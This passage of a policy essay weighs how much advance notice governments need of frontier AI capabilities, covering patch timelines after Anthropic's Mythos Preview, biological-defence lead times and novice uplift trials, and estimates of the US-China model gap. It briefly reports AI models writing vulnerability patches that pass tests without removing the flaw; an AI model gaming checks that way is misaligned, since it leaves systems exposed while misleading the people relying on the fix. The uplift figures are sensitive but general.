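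The experience of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on a vast number of devices, helps explain the delay. In May its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview and ended up with one minor flaw. By November curl had received 45 more reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that Stenberg had published, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine still awaited a decision. In October the project stopped accepting private reports of minor and moderate flaws because so many were arriving from all sources. Curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs, so a larger share of the reports other projects receive probably describe real flaws, but their maintainers still have to do the same kind of checking.

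AI has not yet removed the need for that work. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested whether GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could repair six complex, serious flaws under a range of conditions. Both models had low success rates. They often blocked only some of the routes an attacker could take, or wrote a patch that passed the tests without removing the cause. The sample is small and difficult, but governments would most want quick fixes for flaws of this kind.

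### Was there enough time?

We can roughly apply the lead-time test using these figures. Suppose maintainers learn about a confirmed severe flaw on the day a government hears about the model. If they write the patch in 14 days and a typical organisation installs it 87 days later, the response takes 101 days. This estimate is rough because it adds an average to a median from a different set of flaws, and optimistic because it allows no time for confirming the flaw.

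The table compares that response time with several possible lead times. The first row uses the 30-day government review that a US executive order now encourages before release. The last two rows use the UK AI Security Institute's estimate, cited in the Moody's report, that openly downloadable models trail the best ones in cyber skills by four to seven months. Both rows count from 7 April, which is an assumption.

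| Case | Lead time | Compared with 101 days |
|---|---|---|
| A 30-day preview, then public release | 30 days | 71 days short |
| Notice on 24 February, then public release on 7 April | 42 days | 59 days short |
| Notice on 29 March, then public release on 7 April | 9 days | 92 days short |
| Notice on 29 March, open equivalents four months after 7 April | 131 days | 30 days to spare |
| Notice on 29 March, open equivalents seven months after 7 April | 223 days | 122 days to spare |

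Withholding the model therefore gained much more time than Anthropic's briefings did. If the company had released Mythos Preview to everyone on 7 April, most organisations would have been exposed even with notice on the first day of internal use. A 30-day preview is long enough to write many patches but not to install them widely.

The extra months help only if people use them for repairs, and by November maintainers had still not fixed most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic's control of the model was also imperfect. A small group of unauthorised users gained access through one of the company's vendors, reportedly on the day of the announcement.

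Some defences are quicker than patching. Anthropic's advice to organisations includes requiring a second proof of identity at login, keeping full activity logs and setting up networks with safer defaults. These measures limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet, and an organisation needs only a warning that attacks will soon become easier to start on them. A 30-day preview is therefore more useful for these measures than for patching.

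So far, attackers have made little visible use of the flaws. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, about 5 or 6 percent of flaws discovered in the past were ever exploited, which would mean 22 to 27 of these 442. But attackers have had years to exploit the older flaws and only months to exploit these. Rapid7 found AI playing an operational part in 8 percent of the threat reports it tracked, and its head of intelligence said the surge in discoveries had not led to a matching surge in attacks.

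Garrity takes the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that withholding the model worked, or that criminals still have easier ways to break into systems. The number also leaves out most of the flaws that are still secret and unpatched, which are the ones that matter here.

### Did voluntary briefing work?

The favourable view is that a private company discovered a dangerous capability, warned officials, offered to help them test it and kept it from the public, though no law required this. Most Glasswing partners each found hundreds of severe flaws in their first month. The NSA had the model within two weeks of the announcement. A reporting law could hardly have improved on that for the agencies Anthropic briefed, except by setting a deadline.

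But all of it depended on Anthropic's choices. The system card notes that the company's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model, so a different chief executive could have released it in April without breaking a law or a company rule. Anthropic also picked the partners. Just Security's analysis calls Glasswing a promising start but argues that it leaves too much to individual companies. It adds that European allies questioned why an American firm should make decisions that affect their security.

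The dispute with the Pentagon further weakened the arrangement. In mid-April the White House was negotiating over access for civilian agencies while the Defense Department continued its legal fight, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. One official in that report accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and of using the model to win friends in the government. Officials who distrust a company will discount its warnings, and these officials had a reason to suspect Anthropic's motives.

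Two weeks later the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 organisations to 120. It feared misuse and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the model down for the government. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June after talks with officials. By then the government was a customer for a scarce product and was also judging who else should get it, though no law had clearly given it the authority to do so.

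A legal duty to notify would have protected the government against a less forthcoming company, but it would have done little about the quarrel. CISA knew about Mythos Preview before 7 April and then went at least two months without access. $D$, the earlier term for delays in believing and deciding, was therefore more than 60 days, longer than the whole period of secret internal use. If Anthropic had briefed CISA on 24 February and the agency had taken the same two months to get access, it would have started work in late April instead of June. That would have helped, but the government could have gained more by settling the access question on the day of the briefing.

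### Knowledge, access or staff

The agencies at the centre of US cyber defence faced bigger obstacles than a lack of information. But a lack of information did hinder the technology chiefs who said that nobody had briefed them, and the state officials who read about the model in vendors' reports. They run the networks that attackers would target, and they were the last to hear. The failure lay mostly inside the government, since the White House cyber office could have passed on what Anthropic had told CISA and CAISI.

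Agencies that wanted to scan their own systems had to wait because they lacked access to the model. CISA can learn from a briefing that a model finds flaws in operating systems, but someone has to run the model on a particular network to find out which computers there are at risk. The NSA, which may prefer to leave some flaws unfixed, got the model well before CISA, a civilian agency whose job is purely defensive.

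Access alone would not have been enough. When CISA got the model, the White House had still not set clear rules for using it, and the agency had lost more than a third of its workforce. Its acting director told Congress in April that the agency's resources were "more limited than I would like", while the administration was proposing to cut its budget by up to $707 million. A source told Defense One that agencies with access would still have to confirm each flaw and decide what to do about it.

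For open-source software, the shortage of skilled people mattered most. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check findings. In October, Anthropic responded with a scanner that maintainers can ask to use on their own projects, which moves some of the checking from its contractors to volunteers. The same month, it merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals into three levels of access (Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). Both changes will probably bring in more reports, but neither adds many people to fix them.

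More notice would have been most valuable to a government that used it to hire those people. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it offered partners free use of the model, which they could put partly toward writing patches, and it offered $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. A government that heard on 24 February could have used the next six weeks to sign contracts with security firms and pay the maintainers of the most important programs to clear their schedules. It could have started without using the model or knowing which flaws the model had found.

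## How much notice would biological defence need?

Six weeks of notice would achieve much less against a biological threat than against a cyberattack. A software company can send a finished patch to millions of computers overnight, but factories need time to make masks, and vaccines need months of testing on volunteers. Infections are also harder to contain than hacked computers, which an operator can disconnect, because people may pass on a virus before they feel ill. Egan and colleagues' argument from slow defences is therefore strongest in biology.

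### How long the defences take

The cheapest defence is to make dangerous material harder to buy. Companies that make DNA to order can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious customers. Most US rules on this have been tied to research funding and have come slowly. In October 2023 President Biden told officials to write screening standards for DNA bought with federal research money, and the standards took effect about 18 months later, in April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, still found gaps in DNA screening in September 2026.

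Companies can improve the screening software faster than governments can write rules. In 2023 Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could exploit a weakness in the software. They told the screening companies in confidence, worked with them to produce an improved version in about ten months, and published their findings only in October 2025. This is probably the best example in biology of early private notice working as its supporters hope.

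Disease surveillance takes a long time to build, though it can work quickly once it is in place. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began a national programme to test sewage for the Covid-19 virus in September 2020, and it had about 400 sites 17 months later. Public health officials often aim to detect an outbreak within seven days, report it within one more and start a full response within another seven. Bochner and colleagues (2023) checked 41 outbreaks in five countries and found that only 27 percent had met all three targets.

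Stockpiles depend on how fast factories can produce. The manufacturer 3M raised its US output of N95 masks from 22 million a month in January 2020 to about 95 million a month by the end of that year. Medicines take longer. The US government signed a contract for the smallpox drug tecovirimat in 2011 and received the first deliveries in 2013, but regulators did not approve it until 2018.

In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, a goal of having vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. Britain authorised the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Scientists spent little of that time on design. Moderna injected its first volunteer after 65 days, and trials and manufacturing took up most of the rest. A year after the British authorisation, fewer than half of the world's people had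 received a full initial course.

Preparation can greatly shorten this time. When Rwanda declared an outbreak of Marburg virus in September 2024, researchers started vaccinating health workers nine days later, because years of earlier work had already produced an experimental vaccine. This was the start of a trial, so it did not meet the 100-day goal. New drugs have taken longer than new vaccines. Pfizer needed about 21 months to produce its Covid-19 pill, Paxlovid, even though it could build on research from the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a related disease.

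The table compares these times with three periods of notice. The first row is an assumption, and the others use the examples above.

| Defence | Response time | 30 days' notice | 6 months' notice | 2 years' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn DNA suppliers, laboratories and hospitals | Days to weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improve DNA-screening software | About 10 months | No | No | Yes |
| Quadruple mask production | About 11 months | No | Partly | Yes |
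| Develop a vaccine for an identified virus | 326 days | No | No | Yes |
| Build a sewage-monitoring network | 17 months | No | No | Yes |
| Bring in a DNA-screening rule | 18 months | No | No | Yes |
| Develop a new antiviral drug | 21 months | No | No | Barely |

If the world could meet the 100-day goal, six months would be enough for the vaccine. But the vaccine and drug rows apply only if scientists know which virus to work on, and they would rarely learn that from a notice about an AI model. The notice might show that a model can help people make weapons, but not which weapon anyone would choose. Work on a specific vaccine would then have to wait until after an attack, and earlier notice would help only with general preparations, such as factories, trial networks and experimental vaccines for whole families of viruses.

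Lead time may also be longer than a company's notice. Anthropic sells its strongest model to the public as Claude Fable, with safeguards that block dangerous biology requests, and limits a less restricted version, Claude Mythos, to customers it has vetted. If the safeguards hold, hostile actors have to wait for a comparable model without them. *After Mythos*, by Rosen and Covino, puts China's AI companies seven to eight months behind the American leaders. If a Chinese company published an equivalent model after that gap, 30 days' notice before the American release would give defenders eight or nine months of lead time. Of the defences in the table, only the warnings could be ready by then.

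### What companies have reported

Since 2025, leading AI companies have treated their best models as possible aids to weapon-making, at first without being sure that they were. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards because its tests could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic result in which people using Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as a control group. In July 2025, OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent, though it acknowledged lacking "definitive evidence" that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same for GPT-5 a few weeks later.

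By April 2026 the evidence was stronger but no easier to interpret. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic found it "hard to be confident" about whether Claude Mythos Preview crossed that threshold.

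Two of Anthropic's tests with human experts gave mixed evidence about Mythos Preview. In one, more than a dozen specialists rated the model's help from 0 to 4. The median was 2, meaning that it would save an expert meaningful time, and Anthropic treats that score as a meaningful sign that a model has reached the lower threshold. In the other, biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a detailed plan for a difficult piece of virology, and graders checked for 18 mistakes, any of which would make the plan fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for users of the previous model, Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. Nobody wrote a complete plan, and since all the participants were trained biologists, the test provides little evidence about novices.

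In September, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had crossed the lower threshold. In August, it had already narrowed the safeguards on its public model, Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85 percent, to reduce refusals of legitimate work. Virology and toxicology remained off limits.

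The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19 did. Anthropic does not think any of its models has reached it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's November tests, in which teams of specialists used Mythos 5.2 to develop scenarios. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5, a slightly earlier model. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the threshold, but he wanted Anthropic to explain what score would have crossed it and doubted that this method would detect a sudden jump soon enough.

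OpenAI found a similar weakness in its latest model. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes two pandemic experts who concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra struggled to combine known ideas into new threats. In a separate test, the model had to run several weeks of simulated, harmless laboratory work. OpenAI had not yet decided what result on that test would worry it.

A government that relied on these judgements would have to track changes in the definitions as well as the scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a revised threshold for new weapons. The company had warned in April that the old wording, read literally, already applied to many models because they make almost any scientist more productive. The revision may be sensible, but it makes this year's verdicts harder to compare with last year's.

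### Does AI help novices?

The best laboratory trial so far found no clear benefit from using AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 used AI models and the internet, and the other 76 used the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked through five tasks that modelled parts of making a virus, using harmless materials. The AI companies switched off their automatic safety filters for the trial, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

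Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent, compared with 55.3 percent), and they finished that task about six days earlier. They also got further, on average, through the steps of each task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

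This result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to succeed, but so few did that the trial could detect only a very large effect. If AI had doubled the participants' odds of success, a trial like this one would have missed the effect nearly two times in three. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated a benefit of 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI makes people do worse) to 2.62.

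A second look at the data also changed the explanation for the novices' failures. Many biologists had argued that novices fail because laboratory work takes manual skill, which a chatbot cannot supply. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one of the tasks. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 AI users as choosing the right materials, of whom 12, or 21 percent, finished the task. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, which raises the success rate to 41 percent. Some of the others had followed bad advice from the AI, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Practical skill still mattered, since most of the 29 failed, but part of the barrier was errors in the models' advice, which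 companies have since been fixing.

AI helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a trial in which novices answered difficult biology questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so people more skilled at prompting might have done better.

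Small trials with later models have not settled the matter. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares how much the company's new Beam model and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, help novices write a plan. The company concluded that neither helped materially, but the sample was too small for statistical significance, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

People with some university training in biology may be a greater worry than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that they could gain more from AI because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), the users Anthropic blocked for work that could support biological weapons were scientists. Gounder counts five such cases in the company's report. None of the laboratory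 trials described here measured how much AI helps such scientists.

### Forecasts or previews

A preview of a finished model cannot give two years' notice, because no company is likely to wait that long before using or selling the model. A 30-day preview is also too short to repeat the trial by Hong and colleagues, which took eight weeks in the laboratory and another six months to reach publication. Anthropic ran its human trials for Mythos Preview on an earlier version of the model because those trials took longer than automated tests.

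Governments therefore need forecasts to plan defences that take a long time to build. A health ministry deciding whether to pay for a vaccine factory, for example, wants to know what AI models will be able to do when the factory opens. Models still in training offer the earliest direct evidence, particularly if officials can also see how biology scores changed over several generations of models and how much computing power the company plans to use next. But a model in training may be only months from completion, so a two-year forecast has to cover models that nobody has started to train.

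Such forecasts will be uncertain. In Anthropic's virology trial, users of Opus 4.5 made 5.6 critical mistakes on average, users of its successor Opus 4.6 made 6.6, and users of Mythos Preview made 4.3. Someone who had seen only the first two results might have concluded that progress had stopped. The groups were small and the Opus 4.5 group had an extra day, which probably explains some of the difference. Larger trials, run the same way on each generation of models, would give forecasters much better data, and a government could pay for them.

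Rosen and Covino propose an indicator list like those intelligence agencies use, with a response agreed in advance for each threshold. For biology, a government might decide to start expanding surveillance and mask production if novices using a model still in training completed a harmless laboratory task twice as often as a control group. But Rosen and Covino note that existing US testing agreements appear to cover only models that companies intend to release. A developer could keep a strong biology model for its own research, and the agreements would not require the developer to let anyone test it.

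### Are these defences worth building anyway?

A sceptic can accept that biological defences are slow to put in place and still see no need for notice. Natural outbreaks already justify faster vaccines, better surveillance and larger stocks of masks. Covid-19 caused more than seven million reported deaths, and another pandemic could begin whatever AI companies do. If a government should build these defences now, it has no reason to wait for a company's test results.

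This is right for the general defences, and it considerably weakens the case for notice. But governments have limited budgets, and AI findings could change what they buy first. If models mainly help novices make known weapons, officials can list the likely agents today, stock existing vaccines and drugs for them, and tighten DNA screening. If models help experts invent new agents, those stocks may be useless, and governments would do better to spend the money on masks and on surveillance that can detect an unfamiliar virus. The companies' two thresholds roughly separate these cases, and the evidence so far favours spending on the first.

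Sceptics can also point to how much companies have already published. Anthropic announced its precautions for Opus 4 more than 15 months before it judged that Mythos 5.1 had crossed the lower threshold. Any health official who read the announcement had strategic warning, with more than enough time to improve screening software and nearly enough to bring in a rule. In the month of the announcement, the US government sent its screening standards back for revision. The lack of a confidential briefing did not cause that delay.

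Published results are less useful for choosing between defences. Companies normally release them on the same day as the model and withhold the most sensitive parts. OpenAI did not publish what its two pandemic experts had elicited from GPT-6.2 Astra, because the details could draw attention to harmful ideas. A government could use those details to decide which vaccines or screening lists to update, so there is a good case for sharing them in confidence. Only a few cleared specialists would need to see them, and sharing them would be worthwhile even if public trends were enough to justify most of the spending.

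### Who hears about biological results

The main US arrangement for early access does not cover biology directly. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), uses only a cyber threshold, so a model poor at hacking but excellent at virology would fall outside it. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, and the order does not name the Department of Health and Human Services, which manages the national medical stockpile, among the agencies to consult. A strong general-purpose model might well qualify through its hacking skills, and officials could then test its biology skills too if the terms of access allowed it.

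Biological findings reach both governments by other routes, mostly voluntary. Since June 2025, CAISI's official tasks have included assessing biological and chemical risks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests for them, and in 2025 OpenAI let it try to defeat the biological safeguards on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Government organisations took part in the outside testing that Anthropic arranged for Mythos Preview, which also covered chemical and biological weapons. But a company can decline to share a model with either body, or share it too late for anyone to run a laboratory trial.

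California's SB 53 comes closest to legally requiring such notice, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with making a biological weapon. But the quarterly summaries that developers send the state's emergency services office cover only risks from internal use. A company could reasonably leave out the danger that a novice will misuse a model, because that danger comes mainly from the model's release or theft. The law also requires large developers to publish a summary of their wider risk assessments, but they can wait until the day they release the model.

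## Does judging foreign AI progress require knowing the domestic frontier?

The estimate that 30 days' notice could give biological defenders eight or nine months depended on how far China's AI companies trail American ones. Published estimates of that gap mostly compare models that anyone can buy or download. Companies in both countries also have unreleased models, so a government that sees only the public ones may misjudge how much time it has. Military planners had a similar problem with Soviet forces, and in 1973 the Pentagon created an office to deal with it.

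### Marshall's office

Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, and James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, agreed to set up the Office of Net Assessment. Its founding director, Andrew Marshall, ran it for more than 40 years. According to Krepinevich in *Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust*, the office was supposed to give the secretary of defense an independent view of the military competition with the Soviet Union, its trends, each side's comparative advantages, and likely problems and opportunities.

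A net assessment compares both sides, whereas an ordinary intelligence estimate describes only the foreign country. The number of Soviet tanks in central Europe, for example, meant little until an analyst knew how many of them NATO's weapons could destroy. Marshall's analysts followed trends over many years, because a country that is weaker today may be gaining quickly. They also looked for asymmetries, or differences in kind. A country with better aircraft can still lose an expensive contest if its rival shoots them down with cheap missiles.

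Much of this work was highly classified, and some studies had only one or two readers, according to The New York Times (2025). The office also took on risky research that others in the Pentagon avoided, so some of its projects were of no immediate use to the armed forces.

On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed, its staff reassigned and related contracts cancelled (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). The Pentagon's spokesman said the department would rebuild the office to fit its priorities (Bertuca, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, 2025). By late October Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it, according to a Washington Post headline cited in the encyclopedia entry *Office of Net Assessment*.

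### How CAISI measures Chinese models

The nearest public equivalent for AI comes from CAISI, which tests Chinese models as well as unreleased American ones. Its first evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to GovConExec's *NIST Review*. The Chinese models were behind in performance, cost, security and adoption. In December, CAISI (2025) judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, the most capable Chinese model at its release. It scored slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems, but solved 40 percent of the tasks in a hacking test, compared with 73.5 percent for GPT-5.

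CAISI began to express the gap in months in May 2026, when CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. To get that figure, its staff treated models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability $\theta$ and a task has difficulty $\delta$, the model succeeds with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}.$$

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, which places every model on one scale. CAISI reports the abilities in points, and each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and V4 Pro had 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. The eight months come from looking back to GPT-5, the American model that V4 Pro most resembled.

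On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results and included some that DeepSeek could not have trained on. On one of these, which involves rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a public mathematics test, the two models scored 97 and 100. DeepSeek acknowledged a longer lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

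The gap also varies by skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu, released in June. Overall, the model matched an American one from December 2025, six months earlier, but in cyber skills it matched one from February, four months earlier.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, did better than GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the leading American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code. The best American models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their choice, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. Kimi K3 did complete a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

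### Independent estimates

Outside estimates mostly fall in the same range. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Mozilla put Chinese downloadable models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls, problems with Chinese chips and a crackdown on copying.

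Other sources describe near parity. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap at 2.7 percent. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gives about 3 percent. These figures need not contradict CAISI's, because a percentage gap depends heavily on how hard the test is, as V4 Pro's results in mathematics and programming show. A gap measured in months is more useful for planning defences, because officials can compare it with the time a response takes.

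In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China warned that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer held in cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's September finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. That gap is only slightly shorter than six months. The more serious change is that anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars, whereas Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public.

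American companies have more capable models, but Chinese companies offer cheaper ones that users can download. Marshall's office looked for this sort of asymmetry. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared Anthropic's Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyber tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. A criminal who wants to attack thousands of poorly defended companies may prefer the cheaper model.

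### The hidden part of the gap

CAISI's May chart covered only "publicly released" models. Its July results also included Mythos Preview, a restricted American model, which scored 57 percent on the browser test, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 21 percent for GLM-5.2. Including Mythos Preview almost doubled the American lead on that test, from about 19 percentage points to 36.

The general relationship is simple. Let $P$ be the public gap in months, $U$ the lead of the best unreleased American model over the best public American one, and $C$ the same lead inside China. The true gap is

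$$G = P + U - C.$$

If the best public American model is at zero on a scale of months, the best unreleased American model is at $U$, the best public Chinese model at $-P$, and the best unreleased Chinese model at $-P+C$. The true gap is the distance between the two unreleased models, $U+P-C$. In an invented example, if the public gap is seven months, the hidden American lead four and the hidden Chinese lead three, the true gap is eight months.

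The true gap matters for defence because it is roughly how long officials have to respond after a capability appears at home and before a Chinese company has it too, if they learn of it immediately and nobody steals it. The table keeps the public gap at seven months and compares the resulting true gap with two response times from earlier sections: 101 days to patch severe software flaws widely, and about ten months to improve DNA-screening software.

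| Hidden American lead | Hidden Chinese lead | True gap | What a planner might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | 8 months | There is time to patch, but not to improve DNA screening |
| 4 months | 0 months | 11 months | There is time for both |
| 0 months | 3 months | 4 months | There is just enough time to patch |
| 1 month | 8 months | 0 months | China already has the capability, so protective work is overdue |
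| 2 months | 11 months | −2 months | China is ahead, and withholding American models may mainly hold back defenders |

In this model, early notice gives officials exactly $U$ more months. In the first row, officials who hear about the capability on the day it appears have eight months. If they wait for the public release four months later, they have only four months left.

But knowing about American models removes only part of the uncertainty. Suppose officials think the hidden American lead is between one and seven months, and the hidden Chinese lead between zero and six. The true gap could be from two to 14 months. If American companies tell them the hidden American lead is four months, that halves the range, to between five and 11 months. Officials still can't tell whether they have the ten months they need for DNA screening. They would have to learn more about China's unreleased models.

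The formula also assumes that both countries advance at a steady pace, and it needs separate figures for cyber, biology and other skills. It is most useful for spotting changes in the public gap that reflect little change in actual capabilities. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) notes that the launch came a month after the US government had Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models withdrawn. Anyone who compared only the models on sale would have seen the American lead shrink, although Anthropic still had the models. The House committees say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models, which would cause the opposite mistake by making Chinese companies look further behind than they were.

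### Recognising and explaining a foreign advance

Knowledge of domestic models can also help analysts recognise foreign progress. Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. An analyst who knew this would watch for Chinese models getting better at ordinary programming, and would not spend much time looking for a Chinese project to train a specialised hacking model. Early test results from American companies could also show which skills tend to appear shortly before a dangerous one, so that analysts could test Chinese models for those earlier skills.

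Knowing the domestic frontier can also help officials work out whether a Chinese company copied an advance. According to the House committees, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect the outputs of American models. This technique, called distillation, works only with models a company can use. If a Chinese model had a skill otherwise found only in an unreleased American model, ordinary distillation from public products could not explain it. Officials would then have to consider theft, an insider's help or independent discovery. They could recognize such a case only if they knew what the unreleased model could do.

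The answer would affect policy, because better checks on customers can slow distillation and better security inside companies can slow theft, but neither slows independent discovery. If Chinese engineers had made the advance themselves, Washington would have to plan for a shorter lead next time.

The evidence is rarely so clear. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at writing exploits. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against such work, so a developer copying them would collect few good examples of it. But Moonshot may also have trained its model less on hacking. Zhipu's September model is hard to interpret too. It matched Mythos Preview, which few outsiders could use. But by then Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5 to the public, and Zhipu could have learned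 from that model instead.

### The Two Moonshots exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise that tested how officials might reason about American and Chinese AI progress in a crisis. Participants played senior officials, and someone acting as the national security advisor asked them what the president should do. They first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI here means AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people. Participants then learned that a leading American company had passed a performance threshold, claimed that it had built AGI, and asked for government support.

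Participants had to judge whether either claim was credible. Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they understood AGI to be. Those who expected the first country to build AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted faster, more aggressive action that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Participants often recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and some discussed giving companies access to classified data.

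Predd and colleagues report that participants stressed the need to understand frontier AI both at home and abroad, and to build the government's capacity to do so. This only modestly supports early notice, because the scenario gave participants two technical claims they couldn't check, and they would naturally want better ways of checking them. Predd also helped write the paper behind Mitre's Senate testimony, which makes a similar case. Participants who read the same reports gave opposite advice because they disagreed about what AGI would do, and this result is more informative. A notice from the company would not have settled that disagreement, though a demonstration of the model might have narrowed it.

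### Deterrence without observation

Knowing a rival's progress would matter even more if countries were prepared to attack each other's AI projects. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argued that a country trying to dominate others with superintelligence (AI better than humans in nearly every field) should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that fear of sabotage would discourage it from trying.

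AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the main objection, that deterrence works only if each country can see roughly how close the other is to superintelligence. Chips and data centres are easy to count but may not predict progress, because a better algorithm can achieve more with the same equipment. A breakthrough might come faster than spies can report it, and there are many laboratories and sites to watch. Spying on them could itself provoke a crisis, because information that reveals a rival's progress also helps to copy it.

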